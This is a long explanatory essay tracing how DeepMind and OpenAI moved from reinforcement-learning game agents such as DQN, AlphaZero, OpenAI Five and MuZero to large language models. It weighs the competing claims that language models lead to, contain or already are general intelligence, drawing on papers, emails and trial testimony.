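# The shift from game-playing agents to large language models, and the claim that these models have general intelligence

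## Game-playing agents, language models and the three claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. In the 2010s the best-known laboratories pursuing AGI, including DeepMind and OpenAI, put much of their effort into programs that learned to play games. Between about 2017 and 2023 they moved most of that effort to large language models, which learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers and executives now believe these models are generally intelligent, or at least have the essential part of general intelligence, while others disagree.

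Game-playing agents and language models are both neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means changing these numbers a little at a time so that the output improves by some measure. The two kinds of program differ mostly in that measure and in where the data come from.

### Reinforcement learning in one small game

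In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called deep-sea exploration, which is small enough to follow by hand. The board is a grid of N rows and N columns. A diver starts in the top-left cell, and each move takes her one row down and one column to the left or right. The dive ends after N moves. A chest in the bottom-right corner may hold treasure worth 1 point (in the paper's version, it may also hold a bomb). Each step right along the diagonal subtracts 0.01/N of a point, so a dive that goes right every time and finds treasure earns 0.99.

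The state is the cell the diver is in. Her actions are left and right, and the points are the reward. Her policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. She learns by changing her policy so that the total reward per dive goes up. Nobody tells her which move was correct. She has two unlabelled buttons, and the one that moves her right differs from cell to cell, so she cannot succeed by always pressing the same one.

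An untrained agent presses buttons at random and reaches the chest only if every press moves it right. On a grid of N rows, the chance of that is (1/2)^N per dive. With 10 rows this is 1 in 1,024, which is tolerable, but with 50 rows the agent needs about 1.1 quadrillion dives on average. Until it reaches the chest, its only feedback is the small penalty for moving right, so an algorithm that follows its rewards and occasionally moves at random will learn to stay away from the chest.

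Finding the treasure once is not enough either. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, and correct it after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is a small fraction. In this simple form, the first success raises the estimate only for the last cell before the treasure. The next success raises the estimate for the cell before that, and so on back up the diagonal. Rare rewards slow learning at both stages.

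How slow depends on how the agent explores. Osband and colleagues point out that an agent that goes right whenever it knows how, and guesses otherwise, opens the chest within N dives. But that rule works for this one game, and methods that explore well in general have proved much harder to find. The grid is still used as a test, for example in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), which gives the same odds for random play.

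These difficulties help explain why so much RL research used games. A simulator lets an agent fail millions of times with few consequences. In two-player games, the agent can also practise against copies of itself, which is called self-play, so its opponent improves at the same pace as it does. Nearly every game of Go has a winner, so even games between beginners produce a reward signal.

### Predicting the next token

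A language model has a different task. Take the sentence "The baseball player picked up the bat and walked to the plate." The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given everything up to the final "the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.60 to "plate", 0.15 to "dugout" and 0.05 to "mound", and spreads the remaining 0.20 over everything else, with almost nothing for "cave". (These numbers are invented.)

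The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. Here the true token is "plate", with a probability of 0.60, so the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The loss would be about 3.0 if the probability were only 0.05, and zero if it were 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over very many tokens. To write new text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and calculates the probabilities for the next token.

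No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position. The model also gets a graded correction for each token, whereas a diver on a ten-row grid may make a thousand dives before she learns anything about the chest.

### What the transformer changed

Until 2017 the leading networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and, after each one, updates a running summary of the text called its hidden state. Keller and Eisenmann describe two weaknesses of this design. The summary has a fixed size, so the network compresses or overwrites details from the early chapters of a novel as it reads later ones. The network also cannot process a token until it has finished the one before.

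*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) dropped recurrence and proposed the transformer, in which tokens draw information directly from one another through a mechanism called attention. On its own, "bat" in the sentence above could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the list of numbers that represents it at first may carry features of both. Attention compares "bat" with the tokens before it, finds a strong match with "baseball", and mixes in information from that word. The animal features can then drop away, which makes "plate" a better guess than "cave".

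In detail, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query of "bat" against the key of each available token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens together the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

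This formula can be computed for all tokens at once. A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as the text has tokens, while an attention layer handles all positions in the same number of steps regardless of the text's length. In training, the model can make its predictions for a whole passage at once, provided that a mask hides the later tokens from each position so that the model cannot copy the answer. This suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. However, attention compares every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The model also still generates text one token at a time.

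The transformer's first results were in translation. On English to German, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An earlier Google system built on recurrent networks had scored 24.6 with about the same compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Vaswani and colleagues put it at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) for both systems. The gain in translation is not evidence of general ability, but the transformer let laboratories turn additional hardware into additional training with little waste. They later fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate the amount of training to a model's performance.

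### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model predicts tokens over a very large body of text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a figure of 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well respond to a question with more questions.

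Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after its initial training. Keller and Eisenmann describe the main forms: training on examples of instructions and good answers, training on the preferences of human raters, and training to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Training on raters' preferences uses RL, so developers still use the method from the game-playing agents, but as a later stage, on a model that has already learned from text.

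A base model can also take on a new task without further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed this with the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Researchers had usually retrained a model for each task on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues instead put an instruction in the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example, and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt would hold. The last score matched or beat the best models that other researchers had trained specially for the test under the same closed-book conditions.

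This ability is called in-context learning, though "learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining, and much of the later dispute about general intelligence depends on that question.

### Learning from one's own actions and learning from text

An agent in a game generates its own training data, and its policy determines which states it visits. A poor policy therefore yields poor experience, and the agent can train for long stretches without learning anything. But human knowledge does not limit the agent, so it can find moves that no person has played and learn from the reward that they work. Its skills apply only to the world it trained in, so a perfect deep-sea policy is useless in chess. Researchers who pursued AGI this way hoped that training in richer worlds, or in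 many worlds, would produce broader abilities.

A language model starts from data that people have already gathered. The text covers law and cooking as well as chess openings, a wider range of subjects than any game simulator offers. But the model does not act during pretraining, so it gets no data on what its own actions would cause. The loss measures how well the model predicts the words, not whether a plan they describe would work or a statement they make is true. Training therefore also rewards the model for predicting widely repeated mistakes.

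It is not obvious which of these handicaps matters more for general intelligence, and the answer may depend on how much RL after pretraining can correct them.

### The path claim, the core claim and the arrival claim

Public argument about language models and AGI often runs together claims that need different evidence.

The path claim is that scaling up language models, with modest additions, leads to AGI. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes Brockman as saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI." Because this is a forecast, the natural evidence for it is a trend. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. This is evidence for the path claim. It doesn't support the claim that GPT-3 was already generally intelligent, since the largest model still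 struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. It also doesn't show that the central ability was in place, because a growing stock of memorised patterns could produce the same smooth rise.

The core claim is that language models already have the central ability of general intelligence and lack only peripheral ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a similar argument in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He grants that predicting the next word looks like a narrow job, but says that doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. GPT-3's ability to use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition fits his view. If that is real flexibility, it gives the core claim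 some support. It would not show that more scale supplies the missing pieces, and a model can use a new word correctly while falling far short of a person at most other things.

The arrival claim holds that present models already are AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", in a briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. People who make the arrival claim also disagree about when AGI arrived, and they evidently share no standard for judging it. The investor Marc Andreessen credited a group of models from earlier in the year, as reported in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about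 3 months ago'* (2026), and Agüera y Arcas had declared AGI present in 2023.

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show that evidence for arrival need not support the core claim. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whatever the higher score shows about the complete system, it cannot show that text prediction supplied the central ability, because the harness contributed and post-training may have too. The path claim is more closely tied to arrival. If Astra is AGI, then language models with additions did lead there, and the only remaining question is whether the additions were modest.

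Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs, which resolves part of the dispute. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. If "general" is used in his sense, the core claim and the arrival claim nearly coincide. They remain far apart for readers who also require human-level performance across the board. A single feat settles neither claim. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this level of performance as proof of superintelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied with a question about breadth. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he asked why machines still could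 not fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours.

The evidence is of several kinds. Experiments with game-playing agents show what RL achieved and how much play it needed, while internal documents and testimony are evidence of why the laboratories turned away from it. Measurements of scaling and experiments with further training are mostly relevant to the path claim. Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and experiments that alter a problem or examine the network itself are more relevant to the core claim. Advocates of the arrival claim tend to cite standard tests and striking individual cases, both of which can be checked against observations of models at work. Expert opinion is relevant to all three claims, and much of it is about what the words should mean.

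## Experiments with game-playing agents, 2013 to 2019

Between 2013 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents on increasingly hard games: Atari video games, then Go, chess and shogi, then StarCraft II and Dota 2. Several of these agents beat the best human players, and DeepMind's board-game programs needed less human knowledge with each version. Each agent could play only the game it had trained on, and sometimes only one version of it, but it was reasonable to hope that the same methods would eventually work on problems outside games.

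### Atari games from the screen

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The input was the last four frames of the screen, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, with no labels for objects such as balls or paddles. The reward was the change in the game's score. Because some games award far more points than others, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1.

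For each joystick action a, the network outputs a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action in state s. The system is therefore known as a deep Q-network, or DQN. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is close to the update rule in deep-sea exploration and uses the same r and s′. The maximum is over the actions available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

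Consecutive frames look alike, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. Mnih and colleagues instead stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. At first, the agent chose all its actions at random. The share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there until training ended at 10 million frames.

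DQN outscored all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The same design and settings worked for every game, whereas most earlier systems relied on hand-designed visual features. The learning method was general, but it trained a separate network for each game, so each player was specialized in one game.

DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature* in 2015. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that the study scored different games on one scale, with random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%, and that performance fell severely without experience replay.

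Agents still played some Atari games poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are so rare that random actions seldom find any. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes an agent that started from positions a human player had already reached. Its scores on both games improved substantially, but a person had done part of the exploring.

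### Go, with and without human games

Go has a huge number of possible positions, and it is hard to tell from a position who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that used one kind of network to suggest moves and another to estimate the winner. The networks first learned to imitate millions of moves by human experts and then improved through self-play, with winning as the reward. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. According to the paper, no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board before, and people had expected this to take at least another decade. Later in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

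*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. It was given only the rules and started from random moves. After about five million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) puts the training time at three days and quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning systems could do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. That was right for Go, but the result didn't show whether it would hold for tasks with no rules and no winner.

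### How AlphaZero improves its own play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and returns a probability p for every possible move and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The weights start at random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

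Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it follows a line of play, favoring moves that have a high probability according to the network, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and the program includes this estimate in the average value of every move along the line. As a result, it uses more and more of the simulations to explore good moves.

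In an invented example, the network gives a probability of 0.60 to a quiet pawn move and 0.10 to a queen sacrifice. Most early simulations start with the pawn move. A few start with the sacrifice and reach positions with high values, so later simulations start with it more often. If 600 of the 800 simulations start with the sacrifice, the search gives it a new probability of 600/800, or 0.75. The program then chooses its actual move according to these new probabilities, written π.

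It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, so the probability of the sacrifice moves from 0.10 towards 0.75. The last term, in which c is a small constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. The second term is essentially the loss used to train language models to predict the next token, except that its target comes from the program's own search instead of human text.

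In the next game, the search starts from better suggestions, so it can produce better targets again. This works only if searching improves on the network's first guess, which it usually does. The real game results also matter because, without them, the network could drift towards values that have little to do with winning.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. They then tested their system in 100-game matches, at one minute per move, against the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and AlphaGo Zero.

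| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000, so the network's evaluations made up for a much smaller search. AlphaZero's Go result is less impressive than it looks, because its opponent was not the strongest AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained for more than a month. The short training times also depended on the hardware, since AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

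Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, as with DQN. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded chess moves, so it cannot output a move in Go.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Chess and Go players take turns and see the whole board. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, both strategy games played in real time, each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units, and a match involves thousands of decisions.

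AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, reached the level of human professionals in 2019. It received data about the visible part of the game and learned mainly from wins and losses, but it also drew on human play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) mentions that statistics from human matches guided AlphaStar's choices, such as the order in which to construct buildings. AlphaStar also trained in a league, where some agents practised specifically against certain others. This makes it harder for an agent to rely on a strategy that beats only its latest opponent.

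Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. The program received about 16,000 numbers rather than pixels, describing information available to a human player, such as positions and health. It acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute match, and usually had 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from. A separate copy of the same recurrent network, which had about 159 million parameters, controlled each of the team's five heroes.

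A single reward for winning, given after 20,000 decisions, is a weak signal, so Berner and colleagues added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items. OpenAI Five is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero that an agent can learn from victory alone. It still learned to plan over long periods. When the researchers continued training with rewards counted 6 to 12 minutes ahead, the agent won more often than when they counted rewards over a shorter period.

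By the time it played the world champions, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, not counting the compute needed to run the games. This is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the estimate that Vaswani and colleagues gave for their larger transformer. The agent went through roughly 7 million updates, each based on 1 to 3 million timesteps of 0.133 seconds, which amounts to tens of thousands of years of play.

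OpenAI also restricted the game, allowing only 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once. In August 2018 an earlier version of the agent lost both its matches against professional players at the game's annual championship. On 13 April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

Two games are little evidence of how an agent copes with unusual play, so OpenAI let the public play against its agent for four days. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This figure counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned as wins, but without them the rate is still about 99%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team beat the agent more than once and may have found a weakness.

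### New rules, new levels and new tasks

Dota 2's publisher sometimes changes the game by adding items and abilities or altering the map. A professional player can read about the changes and adjust, but OpenAI Five's developers had to alter its network so that it kept its old skills and accepted new inputs. They called this procedure surgery and performed it more than 20 times in ten months, because of both new game versions and their own changes to the system. They estimated that starting afresh each time would have taken about 40 months in total.

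Surgery also limited how well the agent played. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, with about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the original, whose repeatedly modified network had levelled off at a lower standard.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured a more modest kind of transfer. In their game, CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is the only reward. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so they trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new ones without further training. They tried both a simple image network, of the type used in the 2015 DQN study, and a deeper network. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

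| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but failed a third of new ones. This was an easy test of transfer, since the same generator made all the levels and the rules and goal stayed the same. Researchers usually trained and tested Atari agents on the same games, so the agents' scores could not measure this gap.

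However, RL agents in CoinRun did more than memorise when their training was varied enough. The gap between their performance on training levels and on new levels nearly vanished, and a better network needed fewer training levels. In a maze game the gap also closed, but only after more than 64,000 mazes. The results suggest that agents can learn a general skill when they see enough variations of a task. If so, a broadly capable agent would need a vast range of tasks, each with a simulator and a reward.

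OpenAI had tried to provide such a range with Universe, a platform it released in December 2016. In all of its many games and web tasks, the agent saw a screen and used a virtual mouse and keyboard. Agents learned little there, and Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, later judged the focus on games a misstep. I would not conclude much from this failure alone, because Universe, unlike CoinRun, was not a controlled comparison. Weak algorithms, rare rewards or the difficulty of working through a screen could each explain the result.

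The successes show that an agent can reach superhuman skill through reward when it can practice extensively and winning is well defined. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to extend to any contest between two teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That is a bold claim, but it doesn't cover most of what people do. Writing a useful letter, for example, has no simulator and no agreed score. None of the matches tested whether a champion agent could do anything besides play its game, so even wins against very strong opponents are not evidence of broad ability.

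### MuZero and the need for built-in knowledge

A defender of this research could reply that the method mattered more than any single program, and that each version needed less human help. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games. AlphaZero still used the rules in its search to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which worked without most of the rules and learned to predict the consequences of moves instead.

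The first part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second part takes this state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third part estimates the best moves and the likely outcome from any hidden state. The search then works as in AlphaZero, but on predicted states. The hidden state only has to contain what helps the program predict rewards, good moves and results, so it doesn't have to be a picture of the board. Researchers use the term "world model" for such an internal representation of how part of the world changes.

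MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same algorithm also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%. It beat the previous best agent in 42 of the games. These results are good evidence that AlphaZero's success did not depend on giving its search the rules of the game.

The claim that MuZero plays without knowing the rules needs qualification, because the game told it which moves were legal in the current position and it learned from real results. It also needed a simulator for practice. For its record Atari scores, it used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and reached a median score of 731%. Like its predecessors, MuZero learned each game separately.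 *Learning to Play* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in all 57 Atari games in 2020 with the help of a controller that adjusted how it learned. This made the method more reliable across games, but it did not produce a single player that carries its knowledge from one game to another.

Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that learned models would make it possible to tackle real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. Their results give some reason for caution. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the gains from longer search were small and stopped at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because MuZero's predictions were less accurate.

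## Documents and testimony on why the laboratories changed course

OpenAI published its first notable language model in April 2017, when its main projects included a program that played Dota 2 and a robot hand. By mid-2020 it was best known for GPT-3. DeepMind changed course later, and language models became its main business only after Google merged it with another laboratory in April 2023. Papers and emails from those years record what the laboratories' leaders believed before they knew the outcome. Interviews and court testimony give fuller explanations, but most date from after the success of ChatGPT.

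### OpenAI's language models from 2017 to 2020

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews as good or bad. When they fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote enthusiastic or angry reviews. A simple classifier that used the network's internal state scored 91.8% on a standard test of film-review sentences, a record at the time.

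This "sentiment neuron" was early evidence that a network can learn something about meaning simply because it helps with prediction. Reviews were a favourable case, since a reviewer's opinion affects nearly every sentence, and the network's features worked less well on other kinds of text.

In June 2018 Radford and three colleagues presented GPT-1. They used a transformer instead of a recurrent network, pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books and then briefly retrained it for each of 12 tests. GPT-1 beat the previous best system on nine of them. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1, and the researchers tested it without retraining. It wrote coherent paragraphs but did poorly on many of the tests. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

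OpenAI worked on Dota 2 and language models at the same time. It announced OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent, in the same month as GPT-1, and the agent beat the world champions two months after GPT-2 appeared. The publication dates therefore don't show which line of work OpenAI's leaders expected to lead to AGI.

### What OpenAI's leaders wrote at the time

Their emails are more informative. OpenAI (2024) published a redacted selection during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018. The company wanted to show that Musk had sought a for-profit structure under his own control, so it may have left out unrelated discussions of research. But people who wrote down their research plans in 2017 could not have slanted them to suit a lawsuit years later.

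In February 2016 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, told Musk that the field was still doing "pretty badly with language". He also thought that large computer clusters mattered less than powerful ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind about the clusters, and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster used to be good only for running more experiments at once, but several research groups had recently found ways to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors. Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even in the simple one-on-one version. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months.

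In the June email, Sutskever titled one section "Self play as a key path to AGI" and argued that agents of similar ability will always challenge one another, so they have to keep getting more intelligent, without limit. He mentioned language only in describing an experiment in which agents were supposed to develop one among themselves. He did not mention the sentiment neuron, which he had helped discover and had published two months earlier, though he referred to some smaller projects without naming them.

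In July Sutskever listed ideas that OpenAI still lacked. It did not know how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, for instance by going from counting to multiplication to word problems, or how to make a system adapt to situations it had not trained on. Given enough compute, he expected researchers to find the right algorithm within two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation". GPT-3 later made some progress on both problems, but it did so by predicting text. Sutskever's forecast of convincing chatbots within three years was good, but he was wrong to expect that robotics would be completely solved in the same period.

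Brockman was still committed to self-play in January 2018. He told Musk that it offered a "credible path" and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He also listed the advances that practitioners most admired, including DeepMind's Atari agent and two advances in machine translation. The list did not include the transformer, which Google researchers had published seven months earlier.

By December 2018, OpenAI's plan had changed. Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI would hold a final Dota tournament and then "call model-free RL complete". In model-free reinforcement learning (RL), the agent does not learn to predict how its environment changes. After the tournament, part of the team would return to one-against-one Dota with an agent that did make such predictions. Altman also reported fast progress on language and hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot in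 the following year.

GPT-1 came out between Brockman's email and Altman's, so its results are a plausible cause of the change. The emails are weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up on RL because it had failed. Altman wrote as if the Dota work was nearly finished, and he still planned new robot demonstrations and more research on groups of agents. The Dota work was not quite that complete, however. He had promised a tournament on the unrestricted game, but the agent that beat the champions four months later still played a restricted version.

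### Whether Dota taught OpenAI to scale

Brockman gave a simpler account in May 2026, testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he said that the first Dota agent trained on 16 processor cores. Every week the team doubled the number of cores, and the agent became twice as good. They kept expecting the improvement to taper off, but "it never did". If he is right, OpenAI learned the value of scale from a game and later applied that lesson to language.

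Parts of Brockman's story agree with older evidence. Doubling 16 cores six times gives 1,024, about the number Sutskever gave in June 2017, and he also wrote that more compute was making the agent better. In Y Combinator's November 2017 podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, the Dota researcher Szymon Sidor described most of the project as engineering on algorithms that OpenAI had already implemented. The blog post *Two from Greg Brockman* also quotes Brockman telling the story on a podcast before the trial.

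The details are less reliable. "Twice as good" means little without a measure of skill, and the weekly doubling cannot have lasted long. Seven more weeks of doubling would have taken the project past 100,000 cores, a scale that OpenAI first reported in June 2018.

The compute figures that OpenAI published for its systems offer another test. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| System | Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of GPT-1 |
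|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 0.96 | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | 770 | about 800 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | about 3,800 |

OpenAI used hundreds of times more compute to train its Dota agent than to train GPT-1. The Dota training run lasted ten months and was finished before OpenAI trained GPT-3, which took nearly five times as much compute as the Dota agent. This fits Brockman's account.

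But the order of events does not show that one caused the other. In June 2017 Sutskever based his belief in the value of large experiments on methods from many groups as well as on Dota. When OpenAI's agent beat top professionals at one-against-one Dota that August, Brockman concluded in his next surviving plan that OpenAI should do more self-play. Dota may have persuaded OpenAI to buy more computers, but it gave little reason to think that using them on language would be worthwhile. More cores gave the Dota agent more games to learn from, while a language model needs more text, and only experiments with language models could show whether extra text and parameters would bring similar gains.

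Brockman also testified about Musk's reaction to an early chatbot that Radford showed him. According to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Musk kept calling it stupid and saying that a kid on the internet could do better. Radford was so demoralised that he almost left AI research, and Brockman and Sutskever spent a lot of time rebuilding his confidence. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) calls the system a predecessor of ChatGPT, while some other coverage identifies it as GPT-1. If it was GPT-1, Musk probably saw an unfinished version, because he left OpenAI four months before GPT-1's publication. Radford was the first author of the papers on the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2, so OpenAI's work on language may have depended heavily on his persistence.

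Brockman had reasons to tell both stories. The chatbot anecdote supported his view that Musk was unfit to control an AI company. The Dota story helped to explain why OpenAI needed more money than a charity could raise, a point central to its defence. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reports him saying that annual spending on compute had grown from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion. He also acknowledged a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion. Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

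According to OpenAI's own timeline of the dispute, it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars of compute, but the emails it cites in support are from June and July. In July Sutskever put the eventual cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion, but for the coming year he requested at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running costs. OpenAI did need more compute in 2017, but most of the expense was still a forecast.

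### Karpathy on games and Universe

Andrej Karpathy worked on Universe before Musk hired him for Tesla. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the whole period of RL on games was a misstep, one that OpenAI shared with the rest of the field. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI, because he wanted something more like an accountant, a system that does office work in the real digital world.

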